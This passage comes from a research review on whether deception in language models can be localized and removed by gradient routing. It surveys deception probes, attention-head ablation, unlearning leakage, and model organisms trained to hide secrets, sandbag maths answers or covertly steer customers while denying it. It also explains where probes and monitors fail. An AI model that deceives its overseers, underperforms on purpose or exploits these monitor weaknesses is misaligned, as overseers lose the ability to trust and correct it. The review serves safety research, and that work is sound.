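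Relearning speed is a better test of whether knowledge is gone than of whether deception is gone. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology has many facts to relearn, and a few examples won't supply them. A coding agent that can still plan and predict its readers' reactions might learn to lie again from a few examples, even if the deletion completely removed its old tendency to lie. The agenda acknowledges that retraining can teach a new ability as well as uncover an old one. So slow relearning would be strong evidence that the lying was gone, but researchers couldn't conclude much from fast relearning.

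Defenders of localization concede the most on entanglement. Cloud and colleagues accept that when two abilities depend on the same computation, removing one may *necessarily* harm the other. They argue that gradient routing plausibly allows a better trade-off, but don't claim that it avoids the trade-off altogether. This is easy to believe for biology, where a developer might give up some of a model's detailed knowledge of viruses and keep most of its knowledge of genetics.

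It is harder to believe that routing can find a good trade-off for deception. To write a clear report, the coding agent has to predict what a reader will take from each sentence, and it needs the same skill to write a misleading one. *Deep Deceptiveness* in effect argues that deception in a capable model is entangled with nearly everything useful. If so, there may be no good trade-off to find. But if deception also depends on a separate disposition to misreport, routing has a much smaller target and could isolate it with little loss of useful capability.

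*Selective modularity*, by the gradient routing team, acknowledges that the safety case for routing depends on separating different kinds of computation, and lists when that is possible as an open question. It offers a hopeful comparison with human expertise, which can be surprisingly narrow. Some pure mathematicians, for example, struggle to learn Python. But that comparison is about skills, and deception may not be separable in the same way, since most people who can explain something clearly can also lie about it.

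### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can test, at least in part:

- **Is deception a separate thing inside a model?** Defenders need there to be some units that matter much more for lying than for honest work. Soares's argument suggests that, in capable models, there may not be any.
- **Does a designated region take up deception that nobody labelled?** If it takes up only close relatives of the labelled lies, overseers will find mostly what they already knew about.
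- **Can developers decide where an unwanted behaviour settles?** They might manage it for a behaviour they planted themselves and fail for one that an attacker planted, or one that nobody planted.
- **What does training reward?** Even without a reward for fooling the detector, a model may have other reasons to hide what it is doing.
- **Does information stay where developers put it?** If it drifts into units with harmless labels, reading the labels will mislead overseers.
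- **When part of a network becomes easier to read, what happens to the rest?** The improvement could be a real gain, or it could come from pushing the confusing parts elsewhere.
- **Do detectors that read the whole network lose a signal when it is concentrated?** If so, a developer who localizes deception also needs a detector that looks in the right place.
- **Do overseers keep searching the rest of the network?** To find out, researchers would have to test people as well as models. They could hide a behaviour in a routed network, sometimes inside the designated region and sometimes outside it, and measure how long audit teams take to find it when nobody has told them which.

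## Whether deception sits in one place inside a model

A developer can gather deception into a designated region only if it is separable from the rest of the network's computation. If Soares's argument is right, it may not be separable in a capable model. Most of the evidence comes from ordinarily trained models, in which researchers have used probes to find where a signal is readable and ablation to find which units a behaviour depends on. The two methods often identify different places.

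### Training a deception probe

Labels are the main difficulty, since nobody can look at a sentence and see the intent behind it. A widely used recipe from Apollo Research gets labels from the prompt instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Take a short factual sentence, for instance about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
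2. Feed it to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit the probe to tell which instruction came first.

Leaving out the last five tokens matters because a partial sentence such as "The blue whale is the" isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model. To score a new reply, researchers average the probe's output over its tokens. They often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers.

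Two measures of success come up repeatedly. AUROC (or AUC) is the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. It depends on the score above which an answer is flagged, so a probe that ranks answers fairly well can still do no better than guessing if that threshold is badly set.

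Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. They compared only three layers, but the result is a first hint that the signal isn't confined to any one of them.

### Removing one direction and training again

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Caught in the Act* how many different probes could detect deception. They had six Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance in early layers. They were most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the network, reaching about 90% for one reasoning model.

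The researchers then erased what each probe had used. If *w* is the probe's list of weights, they replaced every activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

*h*′ has no component along *w*, so the old probe gives every example the same score. The researchers then trained a new probe on *h*′, erased its direction too, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones.

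One mechanism can produce several directions that probes can read, so those models may not have a hundred mechanisms for deceiving people. Suppose a single attention head detects a false report and writes the result *s* into the residual stream, with *s* = 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest report. Two of the stream's numbers, *u* and *v*, both carry *s* plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for *u* and 0.5 for *v*. The best probe gives *u* more weight because it is less noisy, and computes 4*u* + *v*. Erasing that direction leaves *u* − 4*v*, which equals −3*s* plus noise. A second probe reading this would still be right about 93% of the time. The probes have found two directions, but both carry the same signal from the same head, and ablating that head would make both probes fail.

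The hundred directions could also come from many separate mechanisms, each writing to a different direction. Erasing directions can't distinguish the two cases, because it changes what a probe can read but not the mechanisms that produce the signal. Some of the directions may not concern deception at all, since an argument for a wrong answer differs from one for a right answer in many ways. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that asking a model for incorrect arguments captures true deception. The experiment does show that a developer can't remove the signal from a larger model by deleting one direction.

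### A common signal with local variations

If deception had one signal, a probe trained on one kind of lie should work on others. Some results closely match this prediction. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on one family of models and applied it to two others, with an average AUROC of 0.933. Nyoma first described each activation in relative terms so that networks with different internal coordinates could be compared. A probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

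These numbers are probably too high. Many of the tests used a few dozen facts or fewer. In a related test across subjects, every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the game. When both the model family and the way of eliciting the lie changed, the average fell to 0.821. This is perhaps the most informative figure of the set, and it is still well above chance.

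Natarajan and colleagues found much less transfer. They wrote 23 pairs of instructions, each usually aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling part of the truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the scores, but further tests on synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception also helps when the type is known in advance. The standard probe did worst on a set of lies told under pressure, where its AUROC was 0.374, meaning it ranked honest answers above lies more often than not. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697.

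However, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the information was present for nearly every dataset, but in directions that differed between them.

Most of these lies follow an instruction to lie, but developers worry about lies that a model tells without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but let it choose whether to do so. The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two directions share a component, but a large part of each is distinct.

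Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous deception. A probe trained to separate instructed fabrications from omissions correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. A team that labels instructed lies because they are easy to produce may therefore route the wrong computation, or only part of the right one.

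Research on truth in general has produced similarly mixed results. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes often transfer poorly between kinds of truth, such as empirical and ethical truth, while a probe trained on all kinds at once does well. They selectively erased directions to isolate some that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and some that a few kinds share. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth becomes readable in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. For the coding agent, a false statement about a log file and a false conclusion about why a test failed might become readable at quite different depths.

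### Models that keep a secret

All of this assumes that the model holds the belief it contradicts. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might just be producing a trained response. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. It found limited evidence that the models in most of these families held the relevant beliefs, so earlier results with them, good and bad, are hard to interpret.

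The researchers built 13 replacements from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Some act on a belief that the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others invent citations on AI safety, or deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and deny it. To make each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the secret and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They had another model tidy the responses, then trained the base model on them without the prompt.

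The researchers checked belief mainly through the reasoning text, keeping a denial only if the model's reasoning clearly contradicted it. They also looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training data, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires choosing the speaker's gender. Gender models built on the older base model acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

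For comparison, the study also tested 31 ordinary models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on prompted lies. These were false answers to trivia questions that each model could answer correctly when not prompted to lie. On these lies, detectors worked better on more capable models. The table shows how three detectors did on prompted lies and on the models with secrets. The Apollo probe follows the recipe above. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied. The third detector uses shifts in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across 50 unrelated questions instead of activations.

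| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the reasoning text did best on the secrets, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours this model, because the researchers kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

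Part of the collapse comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated the two groups. An earlier headline result also depended on the threshold. Apollo had reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues put the figure at 73.2% after correcting the threshold code. The rest of the collapse is a real loss of signal with more than one cause. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it into the model, the Apollo probe still did badly, so it apparently doesn't work well on that sort of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal it detects.

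Fine-tuning might have moved the signal to other directions, or made the model represent its denials less strongly as false. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations. The secret-keeping in the study also came from imitating a prompted model, whereas a deployed model might learn to lie another way.

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on mostly the same secrets. The researchers, from the safety research organization FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In half of the transcripts, the model states something that it has reason to know is false, and the other half are honest. The probes read six layers between 30% and 90% of the network's depth, and the most flexible was a small transformer that combined layers and tokens. The researchers tested it on seven of the Institute's models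 and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model.

So the earlier probes had missed information that was present. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they differ in training data, questions and how they summarize the results, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report no balanced accuracy to compare with the 0.52. Their probe also did no better than simply asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. In these models, at least, information about whether the model had lied affected its next answer.

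The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves gives reason to doubt that a belief sits in one fixed place. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. On the business tier, the probe caught 94% of its false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. On the free tier, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials from the same network. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, a probe that detects no deception provides some evidence about the active persona but may provide very little about the others. The maths result may have a similar explanation, since AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model underperforming.

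### Reading a signal and finding its cause

A signal written into the residual stream at layer 12 usually remains readable many layers later, so a probe can detect deception at layer 30 even if layer 30 computes nothing about it. Deleting units at layer 30 might then change nothing about how the coding agent came to lie.

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Luikham found that the best place to detect deception was not the best place to find a direction for steering it. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, steered best, even though a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 there, barely above chance. Subtracting one of these directions turned 86% of spontaneous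 fabrications into honest answers. The figure was 97% for a direction from instructed lies, compared with 35% for random directions.

Conversely, a direction or feature can reveal deception without giving control over it. Nyoma's direction was easy to read, but adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a game of hidden impostors. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and found two features that detect deception well. Steering with them didn't make the model lie less.

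A monitor can detect deception without reading the part of the model that causes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an agent had begun working on a secret side task, slightly above the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Deletion has to remove the cause, so if a designated region contained only readable traces of deception, it would be useful to monitor, but deleting it would not stop the deception.

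### Switching off the heads

Several groups have looked for attention heads that cause deception, and in simple cases they have found that few matter. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to lie on true-or-false questions, and it answered 2% correctly. Copying the activations of five attention layers from an honest run into the lying run, a method called activation patching, raised correct answers to 63%. Only 46 heads in those layers, or 0.9% of all the heads in the network, had a measurable role.

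In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in more detail in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the computation took place at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Attention heads brought in the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The position that produces the first word of the answer then collected the result at about layer 13. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced the rate of false answers to its ordinary error rate.

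This is the kind of result that would support localization, but the model had been told to lie, unlike the coding agent. Some of those 12 heads may only carry that instruction from the prompt to the answer, in which case the model would tell the truth without them because it had, in effect, not received the instruction.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, avoid this problem by never asking the models to deceive. Instead, four reasoning models play a bluffing game, guide someone through a maze, sell a used car, recommend investments or negotiate a job offer, in settings where misleading the other side is advantageous. To find when a model commits to deceiving, the researchers cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, generate 50 continuations, and measure the share that end in deception. They count a jump in that share of more than 30 percentage points from one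 sentence to the next as a commitment.

They then patched selected heads during the committing sentence, using activations from an honest continuation. They had selected the heads using only the bluffing game, and these made up between 0.8% and 8.3% of each network. In the other four settings, patching them reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence (averaged per token) by 31% to 77%, while patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. So something in those heads matters for quite different kinds of unprompted deception.

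The effect on behaviour was smaller. Steering one model through the same heads for 50 tokens cut deception from 63.0% to 51.9%, and its choice could still flip again afterwards. Depending on the model, only 16% to 58% of deceptive runs had a sharp commitment. The labels also come from the state of the game, so a maze guide that honestly misjudges the shortest path is counted as deceptive. The heads might therefore partly contribute to bad decisions in general, not just to deception.

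*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found heads with the opposite role. It studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, in twelve models from five companies. Many of the heads that respond most strongly to a user's mistake also respond most strongly to false statements in isolation. In a small Gemma model, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both. When Pandey set the shared heads to zero, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

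These heads help the model disagree with the user. If a team found them with a probe for falsehood, mistook them for the source of the lying and deleted them, the model would become much more likely to confirm false beliefs. Huan and colleagues and Pandey both ablated heads that are "involved in lying" in some sense, but ablation increased truthfulness in Huan and colleagues' work and reduced it in Pandey's. A developer would need to know which kind of head a region contains before deleting it.

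Model size may also be a problem. In 70-billion-parameter models, patching the shared heads still changed behaviour, but removing them no longer had much effect, apparently because other heads could do the same job. A larger model may therefore have a small set of units that can control lying and still have no small set whose removal would prevent it.

### What could be separated

The signal that a statement is false is the best candidate for a part that is separate from the rest of the model. Probes can detect this signal in many models, it persists through training that changes behaviour, and in Pandey's experiments a small set of heads carries much of it. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, yet most of the shared heads stayed the same. However, the signal is not itself deception, because an honest agent also needs it to notice that its draft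 contradicts the log. It would therefore make sense to gather the signal in one region for monitoring, but there would be little reason to delete it.

The process that turns a known fact into a false statement looks less specific to lying. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed the direction that separates true from false statements through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At first, the direction was the same whether the model was told to lie or to be honest. From about layer 9, the two versions turned away from each other until they were nearly opposite. The same turn appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no deception. It didn't appear when the model was simply wrong.

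A few heads in the middle layers produced most of the turn and most of the lying. The researchers didn't test whether the same heads also handle the viewpoint task, so there is evidence of a shared pattern but not yet of shared heads. Still, it fits the worry that lying uses a general ability to represent something one way and report it another. That ability would be hard to remove from an assistant that has to explain a customer's point of view or write dialogue for a character who is mistaken.

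The evidence is thinnest for planning and for predicting what a listener will believe, the abilities that matter most in Soares's argument. None of these experiments identifies the units that predict a reader's reaction and then checks whether lying depends on them, so the argument that clear and misleading reports need the same predictions is plausible but untested. There may be a smaller step between those abilities and the falsehood signal, the choice to report against what the model knows. The heads that Merrill and Srivastava patched could be part of this step, which is the most promising target for a designated region. Routing it there would require examples of the choice itself, but spontaneous lies are the hardest examples to collect, and probes trained on instructed lies recognize them less well.

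## Whether routing captures what nobody labelled

No team will label every lie that a model tells in training, so the case for routing depends on absorption, meaning that the designated region also captures what the model learns from unlabelled lies, with little leakage into the rest of the network. If the region learned only from the labelled lies, the team could get much the same result more simply by leaving those examples out of the training data.

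Most of the evidence on this comes from research on unlearning (removing something a model has learned) and concerns topics such as biology.

### Why removed knowledge comes back

The usual way to make a model unlearn something is to train it normally and alter it afterwards. A standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to corrupt its activations on unwanted text. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from a 16-layer model, they changed the neuron weights of only three layers. Most of the weights the model had used for biology were still there, and a little fine-tuning could put them back to use. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) cites work in which merely rounding a model's weights, as developers often do to save memory, brought back information that unlearning had supposedly removed.

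Deleting exactly the right neurons would be better, but ordinary training may not leave any neurons that hold only the unwanted material. The same three researchers tested this a year earlier in *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025). They trained a model with 344 million parameters on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the model memorized them. They used two methods to find and delete the neurons responsible. Both did more damage to the model's general ability when the memorized text was an ordinary story than when it was a string of random tokens.

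They explain this by entanglement, and prove for a simplified network that training tends to store a natural story in features that the network also uses for other text. For example, suppose a story activates four general features, each with a strength of 1, and the network has to raise one output by 1 to memorize the next word. All four weights have the same gradient, so gradient descent raises each by 0.25 instead of raising one by 1. Undoing the memorization later means changing four weights that many other stories depend on.

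A relearning test can show whether a removal was shallow. Some researchers retrain the model on a small, fixed amount of the removed material, which imitates an attacker with little data. Others retrain it until it performs as well as an ordinary model and count the tokens needed. Both tests need a comparison model that never saw the material, because that model would also learn it eventually. A model that has become worse at everything may relearn slowly for that reason alone.

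### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption in 2024 with a method called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added neurons to some layers of a small language model and trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. On selected words in those stories, the new neurons learned normally while the original neurons in the same layers learned more slowly or in reverse. After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

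They then repeated the experiment with labels on only some of the tree stories, treating the rest as ordinary. When any labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 tree stories. Absorption predicts this result. When every label was present, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for general damage. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

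Cloud and colleagues ran a larger test on virology, using a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text, retrained it on two virology documents, and recorded the lowest virology loss it reached. That loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on general text was 0.032 higher.

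The model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology text and 3% less on general text. This difference is real but modest, and the model probably still knows a good deal of virology. Even with the 20 routed tokens left out of the score, the virology loss was 0.171 higher, so the region had taken up much more than the words routed to it.

Lies that escape an overseer are more like the unlabelled data in the virology experiment than in the story experiment, because they usually differ from the lies the overseer catches. In the story experiment, the unlabelled stories were a random sample of all tree stories, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. In the virology experiment, the labels covered only 20 words, and the region also absorbed other words.

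### Measuring the leak

Shilov and colleagues published an improved method, Selective Gradient Masking, in December 2025. It divides the training data into three classes, and an example's class determines which weights it may update.

| Training text | Designated region during the forward pass | Updates the region | Updates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Yes | No |
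| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Set to zero | No | Yes |

Absorption can happen only in the middle row.

The researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and set aside 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for Spanish. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories, deleted the Spanish units after training, and measured how well the model could still predict Spanish. To calculate leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish gave the same loss.

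With a fifth of the labels missing, for instance, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After deletion, the largest model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering would have a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

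In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing. Leakage was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging for larger systems. They may well be right, but the largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so more training could explain some of the improvement.

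Shilov and colleagues have good evidence that little Spanish leaked, but weaker evidence about why. In their gradient measurements, unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the Spanish units, but the ordinary units received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. If the size of an update determined how much the network learned, far more Spanish should have leaked. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters too, but they didn't measure it. They also took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels.

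### Biology in articles about medicine

The same researchers' experiment on English Wikipedia was more realistic. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, trained a model with 254 million parameters, and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They didn't have to hide any labels, because articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment contain plenty of biology without being classed as biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on those three neighbouring subjects.

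After deletion, the routed model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model would after 1% of its training. The figure was 4% or 5% for the two filters. Routing therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter, even though the routed model had read all the medicine and chemistry articles. The missing labels here followed a pattern, so this is some of the best evidence that a region can absorb what a labeller systematically overlooks.

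However, the region also absorbed knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep. On neighbouring subjects, the routed model did only as well as an ordinary model with 38% less training. The equivalent reduction was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. Subjects close to deception include tact, fiction, negotiation and explaining someone else's mistaken view, and a region that absorbed lies might absorb parts of these as well.

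Routing reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 6% less compute would (5% by the calculation in the paper's appendix). Both filtered models got better at general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering went to more general text.

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology. The model altered with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and routed models each needed 92 million. By this test, routing removed biology about as thoroughly as strictly filtering it out of the training data.

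Two results in the appendices qualify this. The routed model was somewhat worse in general, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The routed model then relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first, before the two converged. They conclude that their method may remove some of the knowledge only superficially.

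The routed model had also learned biology badly. Before deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training. Looser masking and a larger region reduced this penalty to 30%, and reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. Poor learning in the region doesn't matter to a team that only wants to delete a topic, but it could be a problem with deception. If lying earns the coding agent a better score and the designated region can't learn to lie well, training can still improve the score by developing the ability elsewhere, from any unlabelled lies.

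### Adding modules for dangerous subjects

Roland and colleagues took routing to much larger models in July 2026, with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Beside the ordinary block of neurons in each layer, the core, they placed four smaller blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). The layer's output is the sum

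*h*(out) = core(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*),

where *h* is the layer's input, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run can therefore give different users different versions of a model. To get five versions by filtering, a developer would have to train five models.

The core and the virology module both run on a batch of virology papers. The module always learns from the batch, but in the main experiments the core learned from only a random half of such batches. Shilov and colleagues never let labelled text update the rest of the network. Roland and colleagues used children's stories on 48 themes to measure the drawback of letting the core learn from labelled text. Their compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a topic as well as the ordinary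 model did after 60% of its training.

When labelled stories never updated the core, the ratio on deleted themes was 0.69. When they always did, it was 0.89, and performance on themes the researchers wanted to keep also rose, from 0.88 to 1.04. The drawback of isolation is therefore that the core can't learn useful general lessons from the stories that never update it.

Much of what a model needs to continue a story about aliens is ordinary English, so these ratios can be high even when the theme has been removed. In a related test, models trained without the deleted themes had a ratio of 0.78, and GRAM had 0.77. After brief retraining, those ratios rose to 0.87 and 0.86. A model altered with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery.

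The most direct test of absorption used the four dangerous or specialized subjects and a model with 400 million parameters. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels and switched on every module for the unlabelled text, so that text could update the whole network. With all modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and a method that trains small add-on modules after the main model. General performance was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering, so general damage can't explain much of the gap.

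The design may have helped, because GRAM's training included labelled text on these subjects three or four times as often as it would otherwise have appeared, which gave the modules a head start. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but say they haven't investigated the mechanism directly.

They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and with both methods the larger models fell relatively further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects. But every example in those experiments had a correct label, so the 5-billion-parameter result shows that routing still separates subjects at that size when the labels are correct. The evidence that routing also works with missing labels only goes up to 400 million parameters.

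When the researchers gradually raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's knowledge of the subject returned gradually and its general performance didn't change. This helps with monitoring because it means Nardo's suggestion of weakening a region bit by bit works for subject knowledge, though nobody has tried it on a module that holds a tendency to lie.

### Why gradient masking failed in one experiment

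The 2025 experiments by Ghosal and colleagues are the main evidence against routing. After failing to cleanly delete memorized stories from an ordinary model, they tried a form of gradient routing. The repeated stories updated only one set of neurons in each layer, and all other stories updated only the rest.

The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on, even though training on ordinary stories had never updated those neurons.

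Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. Suppose the correct output on an ordinary story is 1, and the memorization neurons, which run on every input, contribute 0.3. Training corrects only the remaining error, so the other neurons learn to contribute 0.7. Deleting the memorization neurons then lowers the output to 0.7.

This is the same process as absorption. Developers want it to happen with a lie that nobody labelled, but not with honest work.

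The usual remedy is to switch the region off for some of the ordinary data. Shilov and colleagues did this for a quarter of the English stories and about a tenth of the Wikipedia articles outside biology. In GRAM, a randomly chosen module is switched on for only a fifth of ordinary batches. When Roland and colleagues switched a module on for every ordinary batch, the compute ratio of the core alone fell to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. Cloud and colleagues never switched the region off for ordinary data in their virology test, which probably explains why deleting it harmed performance on general text so much.

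The experiments also differed in what they tried to separate. The repeated stories came from the same collection as the ordinary ones and made up about two-fifths of all the stories the model saw, whereas biology was about 4% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment. The repeated stories contained a lot of information about stories in general, but the general neurons could learn none of it from them. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues also had a large class of text that could update the whole network, whereas every story in the 2025 experiment updated one set of neurons or the other. Ghosal and colleagues chose their training settings by how well the whole network performed before deletion, so the tuning did nothing to make deletion cleaner.

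Their result shows that a strict version of routing fails on material that closely resembles the text a developer wants to keep. It doesn't show that the later methods fail on biology. But their setting may be more relevant to deception than biology is, because false and honest test reports look so alike.

Their own alternative lets the general neurons learn from every story. Each story also activates its own fixed subset of a shared pool of extra neurons, called memorization sinks, while the rest of the pool stays off. General lessons recur across stories and build up in the general neurons. Other stories keep overwriting the details of any one story there, but those details survive in the sinks, which fewer stories use. Without its sinks, the model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. It had still memorized some of the repeated stories' content, since its loss on them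 was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them.

Shilov and colleagues tested a close variant of this design on Wikipedia. The variant kept more general knowledge than their own method but gave a worse balance between what it removed and what it kept. Each team found its own method better on its own kind of material, which is a reason to treat the comparison as unsettled.

In 2026, Ghosal and colleagues extended the sinks to whole sources. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's neurons removed facts found only in that article and kept facts it shared with others, much as retraining without the article would. In a second model, they removed the Harry Potter books. That model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model never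 trained on them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

The developer needs to know the source of each text but nothing about its content, which would make this approach attractive if it worked for deception. However, it removes only what is peculiar to one source. Lies occur in novels, court records, emails and political speeches, so the method would leave a general ability to deceive in the shared neurons. The developer also couldn't request the removal of a tendency to lie, because removal requests have to match sources defined before training.

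### From virology to lying

All these experiments remove something that readers can recognize in the text. Spanish is the easiest to recognize, because many of its tokens never occur in English stories. Virology also has its own vocabulary. A region that responds to that vocabulary will respond to the next unlabelled virology paper, so absorption can begin.

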